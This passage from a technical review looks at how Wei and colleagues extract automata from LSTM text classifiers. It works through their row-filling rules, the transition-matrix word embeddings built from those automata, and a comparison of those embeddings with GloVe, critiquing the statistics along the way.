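Half of the vocabulary therefore occurs about twice or less. With 40 clusters and an initial state, two occurrences can fill at most two of a word's 41 rows. By the same formula, only the 520 or so most common words, under 3% of the vocabulary, occur 40 times or more. So almost every matrix in the automaton has missing rows, and most are missing nearly all of them.

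Wei and colleagues call leaving the zeros in place null filling. If a title brings the automaton to a state for which the next word's row is missing, null filling loses that state's share of the probability, and for most titles no probability is left at the end. Uniform filling gives every next state the same probability, which keeps the total at one but ignores the information in the word's other rows.

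Another solution would be to treat many words as one symbol. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata whose transitions carry ranges of numbers instead of single symbols, so the alphabet can be infinite. The extracted automata had at most four states and matched the networks perfectly on seven simple test languages and on versions of them that use decimal numbers. But the user has to divide the inputs into classes beforehand. For words, this would mean deciding which ones the network treats alike, which is what a contrastive explanation is supposed to show.

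#### Filling a row from similar states

Wei and colleagues fill a missing row with the same word's behaviour in other states. They assume that a word has similar effects in states with similar class probabilities, and measure the distance M[i, k] between two states as the straight-line distance between their centres. State k then gets the weight e^(−M[i, k]), which is largest for the nearest states. They also noticed that many words leave the network in the same state. So a filled row has two parts:

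E_w[i, j] = β · (Σₖ e^(−M[i, k]) T_w[k, j]) / (Σₗ Σₖ e^(−M[i, k]) T_w[k, l]) + (1 − β) · δᵢⱼ

The fraction is the weighted share of the word's recorded transitions that end in state j. The symbol δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same state and 0 otherwise, so the second part keeps the automaton in its current state. The reference rate β sets the balance between the two parts. Wei and colleagues considered how often words leave the network's state unchanged when choosing β, and used 0.3 in their experiments.

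The weights favour similar states only mildly. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 apart, so the most distant state still gets a weight of 0.24, compared with 1 for a state in the same position. If a word has only one recorded transition, such as one to state 9, the distances make no difference. With β = 0.3, each of the word's missing rows gives state 9 a probability of 0.3 and keeps the automaton in its current state with a probability of 0.7. Two rare words that each led to state 9 once will therefore have nearly identical matrices, which affects any comparison of words by their matrices.

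#### The static probability

Sorting outputs into 40 clusters discards much of what the network remembers about earlier words. To compensate, Wei and colleagues mix every matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves all states unchanged:

Ê_w = α · Iₙ + (1 − α) · E_w

The parameter α is the static probability. For every word, the automaton stays in its current state with probability α and otherwise follows the word's original matrix.

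Let dᵢ be the vector of state probabilities after i words, and let Zᵢ = dᵢ₋₁E_{wᵢ} be what it would have been without the adjustment at that step. Then dᵢ = α dᵢ₋₁ + (1 − α) Zᵢ. Applying this repeatedly gives

dᵢ = (1 − α)(Zᵢ + α Zᵢ₋₁ + α² Zᵢ₋₂ + …) + αⁱ I

so each earlier step keeps a share that shrinks by a factor of α with every word. With α = 0.4, the latest step has a share of 60%, the one before it 24%, and the one four words back about 1.5%. This is a crude substitute for an LSTM's gates, because α applies equally to everything. It does no harm to the ranking of distances between words, however, since it multiplies the difference between any two matrices by 1 − α.

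#### A three-state example

Wei and colleagues illustrate the whole calculation with a three-state automaton. They set β to 0.5 and α to 0.2. When filling the row for state 3, they assume that state 1 has twice the weight of state 2.

| State before the word | Counts | After normalising and filling | After adding the static probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
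| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.28, 0.60 |

The first two rows only need to be divided by their totals, 4 and 2. For the third row, the weighted counts are 2 × (1, 3, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0), and dividing by 10 gives (0.3, 0.7, 0). Halving this gives (0.15, 0.35, 0), and the other half of the probability stays in state 3, so the third row is (0.15, 0.35, 0.50).

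Applying the static probability then multiplies every entry by 0.8 and adds 0.2 on the diagonal. The first row becomes (0.20 + 0.20, 0.60, 0), the second (0.40, 0.40 + 0.20, 0) and the third (0.12, 0.28, 0.40 + 0.20). All the published figures are correct.

The rule combines raw counts rather than probabilities. State 1 has four recorded transitions and state 2 has two, so state 1 has four times the influence of state 2 on the third row. Averaging the normalised rows would have given it twice the influence and produced (0.17, 0.33, 0.50). Using counts is reasonable because a row with more observations is more reliable, but a state in which the word often occurs can then outweigh a more similar state in which it rarely occurs.

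### Creating more examples

Running the network on more text provides new information about it, which filling rows does not. The text needs no labels because only the network's responses matter. Wei and colleagues therefore make altered copies of the training titles. In the 2023 version, each word has a 40% chance of becoming one of its five nearest neighbours in a word embedding. Each remaining word has a 20% chance of becoming a symbol for an unknown word. This symbol gets its own transition matrix, which the automaton can use for words absent from the training titles.

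This use of synonyms is safer than Zhang and colleagues' method. When "appreciate" replaces "like" in "I really like this movie", the program records how the network responds to "appreciate" instead of copying the row for "like". The embedding affects only the contexts in which each word appears.

The 2022 version instead gave the i-th most common word a probability of 1/(i + 1) of being replaced, so that rare words would appear more often. This probability rises with a word's frequency, although Wei and colleagues describe the correlation as negative. The most common word is replaced half the time, and the thousandth most common about once in a thousand occurrences. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the method alters about 10% of the words in a text, and half of the replacements are of the most common word.

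Ginn and colleagues also add artificial strings, because training examples alone would leave many transitions unobserved. Leaving these strings out lowered the accuracy of their transducers by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation data they tested.

### How well the automaton matches the network

Wei and colleagues tested the method on two LSTMs. The news classifier has an accuracy of 81%. The other classifies comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, with an accuracy of 90%. Its dataset has 25,000 comments of each kind, four fifths of them for training. The researchers used 20 clusters for this network.

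Their main measure is the consistency rate, the share of test sentences on which the automaton and the network choose the same class. It compares the automaton only with the network, so copying the network's mistakes counts as success. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the class probabilities themselves. If the automaton gives class i the probability aᵢ and the network gives it rᵢ, then

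JSD = ½ Σᵢ [ aᵢ log(2aᵢ / (aᵢ + rᵢ)) + rᵢ log(2rᵢ / (aᵢ + rᵢ)) ]

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, the network might give two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the automaton gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose the first class, so the sentence counts fully towards the consistency rate, but the divergence is about 0.06 with natural logarithms.

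The table gives the results as Wei and colleagues added one step after another:

| Automaton | News: consistency rate | News: JSD | Comments: consistency rate | Comments: JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null filling | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Uniform filling | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Filling from similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| With the static probability | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
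| With altered copies as well | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from how the method fills missing rows. On the news titles, filling them from similar states instead of uniformly added 20 percentage points, while the static probability and the altered copies added 2 each, or about 160 of the 8,000 test titles. The gains on the comments were smaller because uniform filling already did well there. With two classes instead of seven, an imprecise automaton is more likely to give the right class.

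The later steps helped more when the filling was poor. With uniform filling on the news titles, the static probability raised the consistency rate from 60% to 71%, and the altered copies raised it to 76%. This suggests that these steps partly compensate for bad rows.

The whole extraction took 85 seconds for the news titles and 315 seconds for the comments, not counting the time spent training the networks. The running time grows in proportion to the amount of text and the square of the number of states.

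#### The cost of standing still

The static probability improved the consistency rate but raised the divergence from 0.10 to 0.13 on the news titles. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.4 there, so after the last word, 40% of the probability stays where it was before that word. If the last word is decisive, the automaton's class probabilities will be less extreme than the network's. The top class often stays the same, so the consistency rate doesn't fall, but the probabilities match the network's less closely. For the comments they used α = 0.2, and the divergence rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. They recommend keeping α small; at α = 1, the automaton would never leave its initial state.

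Filling from similar states beat uniform filling for values of β below 0.7, and worked best below 0.5. So when evidence is missing, assuming that a word probably does nothing works better than relying heavily on its behaviour elsewhere. As the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50, null and uniform filling became steadily worse, because the same occurrences of each word had to cover more rows. Filling from similar states did better than both at every number of clusters.

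#### How far to trust the figures

The 2022 and 2023 papers report the same consistency rates but describe different rules for altering the titles, so it is unclear which rule produced the figures of 84% and 94%. The 2023 paper also gives the total gain over uniform filling on the news titles as 22%, but its own figures, 60% and 84%, are 24 points apart. Wei and colleagues seem to have chosen α and β using the same measurements they report, which could make the final results slightly too favourable.

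The comparison with earlier work is indirect. Wei and colleagues rejected synonym filling because it slows the automaton on new sentences, but they didn't test it on their own networks. Zhang and colleagues' 77% for news titles and 86% for comments come from other LSTMs, with different vocabularies and numbers of states.

Null and uniform filling are also weak baselines. Bag-of-words models came within a few points of recurrent networks in labelling reviews, so a bag-of-words model fitted to the LSTM's outputs might match its labels for news titles as well as the automaton does. Without that comparison, the consistency rate doesn't show how much the automaton's states contribute. The rate also measures agreement on whole sentences, so it doesn't show whether any particular word's matrix is accurate.

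## Transition matrices as word embeddings

Wei and colleagues compare words by comparing their matrices. A word's transition matrix embedding (TME) is its transition matrix written out as one long vector, row after row:

e_w[j + n(i − 1)] = E_w[i, j]

In this formula, n is the number of abstract states, and E_w is the final matrix, including the filled rows and the static probability. With 40 clusters and an initial state, each word in the news titles has 41² = 1,681 coordinates. Each coordinate of a TME is the probability that the word takes the automaton from one particular state to another, whereas a single coordinate of a GloVe vector has no obvious meaning.

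The transition distance between two words is the distance between their TMEs. Wei and colleagues define it as the straight-line distance divided by the number of coordinates, but this definition doesn't fit the thresholds they use. Two rows of probabilities are at most √2 apart, so two 41 × 41 matrices are at most √82, or 9.06, apart. Dividing by the 1,681 coordinates gives a maximum of 0.0054, yet they search for word pairs with a transition distance of at least 0.01. They may have divided the sum of squares by 1,681 before taking the square root, which would allow distances of up to 0.22. The divisor doesn't affect the ranking of word pairs, so undivided distances are simpler to use.

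The distance treats all states as equally different. If one word leads to state 8 and another to state 9, their rows are √2 apart even if the two states have almost the same class probabilities. The distance also gives rows for rarely visited states as much weight as rows for common ones.

### The influence score

The influence score takes both of these things into account. It is the average shift in class probabilities that the automaton attributes to a word:

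IS(w) = Σᵢ uᵢ Σⱼ E_w[i, j] (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The centre ρᵢ is the list of class probabilities for state i, so ρⱼ − ρᵢ is the change in those probabilities when the automaton moves from i to j. The inner sum weights each change by its transition probability, which gives the expected change when the automaton reads w in state i. The outer sum averages these expected changes over the starting states, weighting each state i by its frequency uᵢ in the data, and gives one number for each class.

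Since each row of E_w adds up to one, the formula simplifies to

IS(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ E_w[i, j] ρⱼ − Σᵢ uᵢ ρᵢ

The second term is the same for every word, so ranking words by their score for a class gives the same order as ranking them by the average probability of that class after the word. The probabilities in each term add up to one over all classes, so a word's scores add up to zero.

The table describes an invented automaton with three states and two classes, health and sport. The word "instead" switches the topic.

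| State before the word | Health probability | Frequency | "clinic" leads to | Change in health probability | "instead" leads to | Change in health probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| health | 0.9 | 0.3 | health 1 | 0 | undecided 0.5, sport 0.5 | −0.60 |
| undecided | 0.5 | 0.4 | health 0.8, undecided 0.2 | +0.32 | undecided 1 | 0 |
| sport | 0.1 | 0.3 | undecided 0.5, sport 0.5 | +0.20 | health 0.5, undecided 0.5 | +0.60 |

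With the states in this order, the TME of "clinic" is (1, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and that of "instead" is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is 1.81. The influence score of "clinic" for health is 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 0.19, and its score for sport is −0.19.

"Instead" has a score of −0.18 + 0 + 0.18 = 0 for both classes, because its opposite effects in the health and sport states cancel. A word like "the" that never changes the state also scores zero. But the TMEs of "instead" and "the" are 1.73 apart, which is more than the distance between those of "clinic" and "the" (1.33).

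The cancellation also depends on how often the network is in each state. If those frequencies were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, "instead" would score −0.12 for health, even though its matrix would be the same. A word's influence score therefore depends partly on the other words in the data, because they determine these frequencies.

### Influential words in the news titles

Wei and colleagues ranked the whole news vocabulary by influence score. These are the six highest-ranked words for each class:

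| Class | Most influential words |
|---|---|
| Sport | players, lockout, rangers, sox, knicks, basketball |
| World | libyan, pakistan, yemen, sudan, gaddafi, syrian |
| US | florida, county, wildfire, layoffs, massachusetts, mid-atlantic |
| Business | stocks, dollar, consumer, goldman, mortgage, wall |
| Health | disease, crackers, cancer, asthma, patients, exercise |
| Entertainment | idol, cannes, arthur, gotti, beaver, mccreery |
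| Science and technology | 3ds, playstation, icloud, software, gmail, windows |

Most of these words clearly belong to their class. The less obvious entertainment words "beaver" and "arthur" refer to the 2011 films *The Beaver* and *Arthur*, and many of the other names were also in the news that year. A dictionary or a general embedding would be unlikely to group "beaver" with "cannes", so the list reveals something specific to the training data.

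Wei and colleagues take the lists as confirmation that the score finds the words the network relies on, but the evidence is weaker than that because class counts alone would probably produce similar lists. They left out the lists for the Wikipedia comments because of their offensive language.

They also plotted the scores of four words across all seven classes. "Basketball" has a high score for sport, "dollar" for business, and "apple" for both business and science and technology. "Happy" has about the same score for every class. Since a word's scores add up to zero, its scores must all be close to zero, so on average "happy" has almost no effect on the label.

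The average profile of "apple" is compatible with at least two explanations. The word could make both business and technology more likely in every state, or it could favour business in titles that already mention money and technology in titles that mention software. The rows of the word's matrix could show which is correct, if "apple" occurs often enough in both kinds of state.

### What the t-SNE plots can show

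To compare TMEs with GloVe vectors, Wei and colleagues took the 50 most influential words for each class, 350 in all, and plotted both embeddings with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The words clustered differently in the two plots. They conclude that TMEs are quite different from general embeddings and reflect the task.

t-SNE first turns the distance d_ij between each pair of points into the probability that point i would pick j as a neighbour:

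P(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d_ik² / 2σᵢ²)

It sets σᵢ separately for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the page until their neighbour probabilities there are as close as possible to the original ones.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how strong the clusters are. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged because each σᵢ rescales to match. Adding a constant C to every squared distance also leaves them unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. A large C makes all the points almost equally far apart, so any plot with clear clusters could have come from such data. Bergam and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from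 measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from that of the real data. They also found that changing the squared distances between 200 almost equidistant points by about 1% produced completely different plots.

For TMEs, the plot would therefore look the same for any static probability below 1, and it would not show noise of equal size in every squared distance. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far apart, so the plots are still a reasonable way to look for groups. To measure how strong the groups are, Wei and colleagues would need the original distances. They could use the silhouette score, which compares each word's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class.

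The choice of words also favours the TMEs over the GloVe vectors, because the score that selected the 350 words comes from the same matrices as the TMEs. Words with a high score for health tend to lead to health states, so their matrices are almost bound to resemble one another. The plot would be fairer if the words were chosen by a rule that doesn't use the automaton, such as their frequency in each class.

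### How the extraction settings shape distances

Transition distances depend partly on the extraction parameters α and β. The static probability α adds the same term to every word's matrix. This term cancels when two words are compared, which leaves every distance multiplied by 1 − α, or 0.6 when α = 0.4. Influence scores shrink by the same factor, because staying in a state doesn't change any probabilities. Rankings stay the same, but a fixed threshold for calling two words close becomes looser as α increases. The news titles and the comments use different values of α, so their distances aren't directly comparable.

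#### Missing rows make rare words look alike

The reference rate β has a less even effect. Suppose that neither a nor b ever occurred in state i. The filling rule gives each word a row that stays in state i with probability 1 − β and otherwise follows r, the word's weighted record from other states. The staying part cancels again, leaving

E_a[i] − E_b[i] = β (r_a[i] − r_b[i])

With β = 0.3, the squared difference in such a row is at most 2 × 0.3², or 0.18, compared with at most 2 for a row in which both words occurred. Most rows are missing for most words, so rare words tend to look alike. Before the adjustment for α, two words that each occurred once, in different states and with different destinations, are about 3.2 apart. Two common words can be up to 9.06 apart.

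The filling also makes rare words resemble "the". For example, a common word might lead to state 9 from every state, while a rare word occurred only once, in state 4, and also led to state 9. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two words. But in 39 of its 41 rows, the rare word has a 0.7 probability of staying in the same state that the common word doesn't have. The words agree in row 4, where the rare word occurred, and in row 9, where staying in the same state means going to state 9. The distance between them is √(39 × 2 × 0.7²), or 6.2. The distance from the rare word to a word that never changes the state is √(39 × 2 × 0.3² + 2), or 3.0, about half as far.

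Filled rows can also make a word seem influential when its recorded transitions show no effect. Suppose a word occurs once, in a state with a health probability of 0.94, and leaves the network in that state. Its only recorded transition shows no effect, but every filled row gives this health state a probability of 0.3. If the average health probability over all states is 1/7, the word's influence score for health is 0.6 × 0.3 × (0.94 − 0.14), or about 0.14. A word that led to this state from every state would score about 0.48. So a rare word scores as mildly medical just because it appears in health titles. Wei and colleagues don't give word frequencies with their lists, so it isn't clear how much of the score of a surprising word like "crackers" comes from filled rows.

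#### Rows with one observation make them look different

A row that rests on one observation has the opposite problem. Such a row always has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, even if the word would lead to several states in a larger sample. Suppose that two words have exactly the same transition probabilities pⱼ in some state, and that they occur there n_a and n_b times. If the occurrences are independent, the expected squared distance between their estimated rows is

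(1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²)(1/n_a + 1/n_b)

For a word that leads to either of two states with equal probability, the first factor is 0.5. If each word occurs once, the rows are identical half the time and √2 apart the other half, so the expected squared distance is 1 even though the true distance is zero. If each word occurs 20 times, it falls to 0.05.

The error spreads through the filled rows because they copy the same few transitions. For example, two rare words might each lead to state 9 or state 12 with equal probability, and each occur only once, in different states. The distance between them then depends only on chance. It is 1.4 if both lead to state 9, and 3.2 if one leads to state 9 and the other to state 12.

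Noise biases the distances between estimates upward, so they stay above zero even when the true distance is zero, as *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains for patterns of brain activity. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) adds that the bias differs between conditions if the noise does, which can favour the wrong model. Word frequencies differ by factors of thousands, so the problem is likely to be severe for transition distances.

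GloVe vectors are also less reliable for rare words. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) estimated the uncertainty of each vector trained on a century of American English and found that it falls smoothly as word frequency increases. They argue that a list of nearest neighbours without error bars does not show which similarities rest on little data. The reference embedding may still be reliable for a word that is rare in news titles, because it is usually trained on far more text.

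### How much of a distance is noise?

An investigator could check this by dividing the occurrences of "exercise" into two random halves, building a transition matrix from each, and measuring the distance between them. Both matrices describe the same word, so any distance between them is noise. If the matrices for "exercise" and "sports" are no further apart than those for the two halves of either word, the data are no evidence that the network treats the two words differently.

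Researchers who study how word meanings change over time have used this kind of check. The *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes a test by Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman, who drew 30 samples of text from 1999. Hardly any word can have changed meaning between these samples, but the standard measures of change still gave positive scores. Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved that, for vectors based on word counts, the average distance between two samples of the same word is larger for rarer words.

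*A Wind of Change* (2019) uses a variant that would suit pairs of words. It pools all the sentences that contain a word, shuffles them and splits them again into groups of about the original sizes. For "exercise" and "sports", the investigator would pool the recorded transitions of both words and randomly reassign them, keeping each word's number of transitions from each starting state fixed. Repeating this many times gives the range of distances to expect if the two words were interchangeable. Shuffling within starting states matters because the two words occur in different kinds of title, and an unrestricted shuffle would change which rows are missing.

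It is also possible to subtract the noise. Let a₁ and a₂ be the estimates from the two halves of word a, and b₁ and b₂ those for word b. Then

(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂) = ½(|a₁ − b₂|² + |b₁ − a₂|²) − ½(|a₁ − a₂|² + |b₁ − b₂|²)

The right-hand side is the average squared distance between the words minus the average squared distance between halves of the same word. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) derives this relationship for brain recordings. If the errors in the two halves are independent and average to zero, the expected value is the true squared distance. The result can be negative, which means that the data show no difference.

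These checks have practical limits:

- A word needs enough occurrences to split. By Zipf's law, only about 1,040 of the 20,317 words in the news titles, or 5%, occur 20 times or more.
- Each half contains half the data, so its estimates are noisier than those from all the occurrences. For two words of similar frequency, the squared distance between halves is roughly twice the noise in the full comparison.
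- The altered copies of a title aren't independent of the original, so all versions of a title have to go in the same half.
- Subtracting the noise doesn't remove the bias from filled rows, because both halves contain it. It would be safer to use only rows in which both halves of both words have observations.

Wei and colleagues do not report how noisy their distances are. The distances may well be reliable for common words such as "exercise", but for most of the vocabulary they probably reflect the filling rule and chance more than the network.

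A distance well above the noise could still have nothing to do with training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, clustered their activations with k-means and estimated the transition matrix between the clusters. When the symbols made the hidden state easy to identify, the mismatch with the true matrix was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 after shuffling the cluster labels. Training helped more when the state was harder to identify (0.221 for trained networks, 0.271 for untrained ones). Untrained networks would also be a useful control for TMEs. An untrained classifier's outputs vary only slightly, but k-means would still divide them into 40 clusters, and the resulting matrices would differ from word to word.

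### Words that change the state but not the output

The automaton's states are clusters of outputs, so even with more data, a word that changes the hidden state without changing the output would leave the automaton in the same state. "Not" can do this in a sentiment classifier by moving the hidden state sideways from the line along which the network counts positive and negative words. Its matrix would then be close to the identity matrix, and its TME and influence score would be similar to those of "the".

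The effect of "not" reappears in the matrices of the words that follow it. Suppose that "bad" occurs 100 times in a neutral state, 10 of them straight after "not". It leads to a positive state in those 10 cases and to a negative state in the other 90. The neutral state's row in the matrix for "bad" therefore has a probability of 0.9 for the negative state and 0.1 for the positive one. This makes "bad" slightly unpredictable in the automaton, and "not bad" has the same 90% chance of being negative as "bad" alone.

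In practice, the matrix for "not" may capture some of the word's effect. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo excluded the direction of the line when they looked for modifier directions, so their result doesn't rule out that "not" also moves the state along it. A network might well learn to treat "not" as mildly negative if the word is more common in bad reviews. The matrix would include that part of the effect but still miss the reversal of the next word.

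Confident outputs hide changes for a different reason. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 6 in favour of health, which is a probability of 99.8%. A sporting word that lowers the logit by 2 reduces the probability to 98.2%, and both outputs would probably fall in the same cluster. The word's row for the confident state would then show no change, although the word lowered the logit by a third. The same word would reduce a probability of 50% to 12%.

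Modifiers are probably less of a problem for news topics than for sentiment. In topic classifiers like those Aitken and colleagues studied, context hardly alters a word's effect, so the outputs show most of what a word does, except when the network is already confident. Modifiers are a greater risk in the classifier of toxic comments, because "not" can change whether a comment is an insult.

Clustering hidden states instead of outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did, could separate the state after "not" from the state before it, but wouldn't necessarily do so. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the sideways moves lie outside the two directions in which the hidden states vary most. K-means mainly divides points along the directions of greatest variation, so with only a few dozen clusters it might put both states in the same one.

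## Word pairs on which the network and a general embedding disagree

Ranking words by their transition distance from "therapy" would probably put other medical words near the top, which would surprise nobody. Wei and colleagues therefore look for pairs that a general embedding would not predict. They compare the transition distance between two words with their reference distance, which is the distance between the same two words in GloVe. For words a and b with transition matrix embeddings e_a and e_b and GloVe vectors g_a and g_b, the two distances are

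d_T(a, b) = ‖e_a − e_b‖

d_S(a, b) = ‖g_a − g_b‖

A collaborative pair has a small d_T and a large d_S, and an adversarial pair has a large d_T and a small d_S. Every pair of words falls into one of four combinations:

| | Close in GloVe | Far apart in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Close in transition distance | The measures agree that the words are alike | Collaborative pair |
| Far apart in transition distance | Adversarial pair | The measures agree that the words differ |

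Wei and colleagues publish examples of both kinds of disagreement but don't report how many pairs fall into each cell, so it is unclear whether disagreement is rare or common.

### The published examples

They give one pair of each type for each news topic:

| Topic | Collaborative pair | Adversarial pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | lakers, wozniacki | cup, cups |
| World | yemen, gaddafi | yemen, usa |
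| US | wildfire, texas | wildfire, tsunami |
| Business | wall, mortgage | wall, behind |
| Health | therapy, rice | exercise, sports |
| Entertainment | cannes, bieber | diana, williams |
| Science and technology | climate, software | windows, open |

The Lakers are a basketball team and Caroline Wozniacki is a tennis player, so general text rarely uses the two names in the same way, but for a topic classifier both are evidence of sport. The network also matches "therapy" with "rice", which is stranger. Zhang and colleagues use the title "recipes for health roasted leeks" as an example, so the health section may print recipes, which would make "rice" evidence of the health topic.

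Each collaborative pair seems to consist of two unrelated words that indicate the same topic. In three of the pairs ("yemen" and "gaddafi", "wall" and "mortgage", "climate" and "software"), both words are among the ten most influential for their class, so the influence scores had already grouped them. Counting how often each word occurs in each class might have grouped them too.

Few of the adversarial pairs are synonyms, although Wei and colleagues describe them that way. "Cup" and "cups" are forms of one noun. Yemen and the USA are both countries, and wildfires and tsunamis are both disasters, but the words in each pair aren't interchangeable. "Wall" and "behind" are different parts of speech. The best example of an adversarial pair is "exercise" and "sports", which are close in everyday meaning but have high influence scores for different topics, health and sport.

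### From disagreement to task meaning

The argument from these pairs to a conclusion about the network has two premises:

1. The distance between two words' transition matrices measures how differently the network treats them.
2. The distance between their GloVe vectors measures how much their ordinary meanings differ.

If both premises are true, the network relates the words in a way that ordinary English does not, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to the task. The first premise is more reliable for common words than for rare ones, because the transition distances for rare words mostly reflect noise and filled rows.

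Because the method searches for disagreement, errors in either distance matter more than usual. The 20,317 words in the news titles form about 206 million pairs. Even if the network had learned ordinary meanings perfectly, GloVe would be wrong about some of these pairs, and the search would select those pairs as examples of task-specific meaning.

### How well GloVe captures ordinary meaning

#### Similar words and related words

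*SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity from association. A car is similar to a bike because both have wheels and carry people, but it is only associated with petrol. WordSim-353, an older test of word embeddings, mixes the two and rates "coffee" and "cup" as more alike than "car" and "train".

To measure similarity alone, Hill and colleagues recruited 500 native English speakers to rate 999 pairs of words, with about 50 people rating each pair. The instructions gave "car" and "tyre" as an example of words that are related but not very similar. Another test, MEN, has 3,000 pairs rated for relatedness. Carlson and colleagues compared GloVe with both sets of ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if the embedding puts the pairs in the same order as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

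| GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MEN (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.371 | 0.737 |
| 2024, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.338 | 0.690 |
| 2024, web pages, books and Reddit | 0.270 | 0.651 |

GloVe is fairly good at measuring whether words are related, but poor at measuring whether they have similar meanings. This would explain adversarial pairs such as "wall" and "behind", which are related because things are often behind walls.

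Changing the version of GloVe could also change which words count as a contrastive pair, even if the network stays the same. Carlson and colleagues counted the MEN pairs on which only one version was close to the human rating. Of these pairs, the 2014 vectors were close on 197 and the 2024 vectors on 70.

#### Opposites

Opposites occur in almost the same contexts, so GloVe places them close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east", and both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". The 2024 vectors also place opposites close together. Carlson and colleagues looked at the ten SimLex-999 pairs on which each set of these vectors differed most from the human ratings. Opposites rated as similar, such as "agree" and "argue", made up all ten pairs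 for the vectors trained on web pages, books and Reddit, and six of the ten for those trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

For some classifiers, an adversarial pair can reveal a distinction that the reference embedding has missed. A network that labels restaurant reviews should treat "good" and "bad" very differently. If GloVe places them close together, they form an adversarial pair even though the network has learned the ordinary difference between them. "Yemen" and "usa" may be a milder case, since they are different countries.

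#### Words with several senses

GloVe has one vector per spelling, so a word's different senses share a vector. All but one of the Stanford NLP Group's GloVe releases also ignore capital letters, so Microsoft's Windows has the same vector as the windows of a house. In news titles, "windows" probably means the software most of the time, and "wall" is often part of "Wall Street". The adversarial pair "windows" and "open" may therefore only show that the titles use one sense more often than general text does. Any model trained on the titles could learn this, whatever its task.

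A single distance can be too simple even for words with one sense. The Stanford NLP Group gives the example of "man" and "woman", which are similar because both describe human beings but are often considered opposites. The group also reports that the vectors change systematically with word frequency, for reasons unlikely to be linguistic, so the reference distance between a common word and a rare one may partly reflect their difference in frequency.

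### Other references

#### Human ratings

People could not directly judge the similarity of all 206 million pairs, but they could check a shortlist. Hill and colleagues' participants each rated 119 pairs in 8 to 21 minutes, so 50 people could rate 119 candidate pairs in 7 to 18 hours of combined work. Their ratings would remove pairs such as "wall" and "behind" from the list of supposed synonyms.

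The SimLex-999 ratings would be little help with news titles. Hill and colleagues excluded capitalised words, and therefore most names. They also excluded pairs that mix parts of speech, which they thought would be very difficult to rate. Human judgements also vary, and the average rank correlation between two raters was 0.67.

#### A dictionary network

WordNet is a hand-built dictionary that arranges word senses in a hierarchy of categories. Hill and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1 for how close two words are in this hierarchy. For words with several senses, the score is based on the closest pair of senses, which avoids the blending of senses in GloVe's vectors.

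They compared this score with about 72,000 pairs from a free-association experiment, in which people wrote the first related word that came to mind. More than 10% of these pairs scored below 0.25. "Lung" and "disease", for example, scored only 0.105, because an organ and an illness belong to different categories. With WordNet as the reference, these two words would therefore be far apart and would form a collaborative pair in almost any network that had learned to recognise health news, which would be a correct but trivial result.

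#### A corrected embedding

Mrkšić and colleagues instead correct an existing embedding with lists of synonyms and opposites, a procedure they call counter-fitting. It adjusts the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties:

- For each pair of opposites, max(0, 1 − d), where d is the cosine distance between their new vectors. This pushes opposites apart until their vectors are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls them together.
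- For each pair of words that were neighbours in the original embedding, max(0, d − d_old), where d_old is their original distance. This keeps neighbourhoods together as words move.

Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation of one set of GloVe vectors with SimLex-999 from 0.41 to 0.58. The average human rater has a correlation of 0.78 with the combined ratings. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduces a successor called Attract-Repel, which also takes account of other words' vectors when it moves a pair.

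A corrected embedding covers a large vocabulary, unlike human ratings. But it still has one vector per spelling, and lists of synonyms and opposites provide little information about names such as "bieber".

#### A network trained on another task

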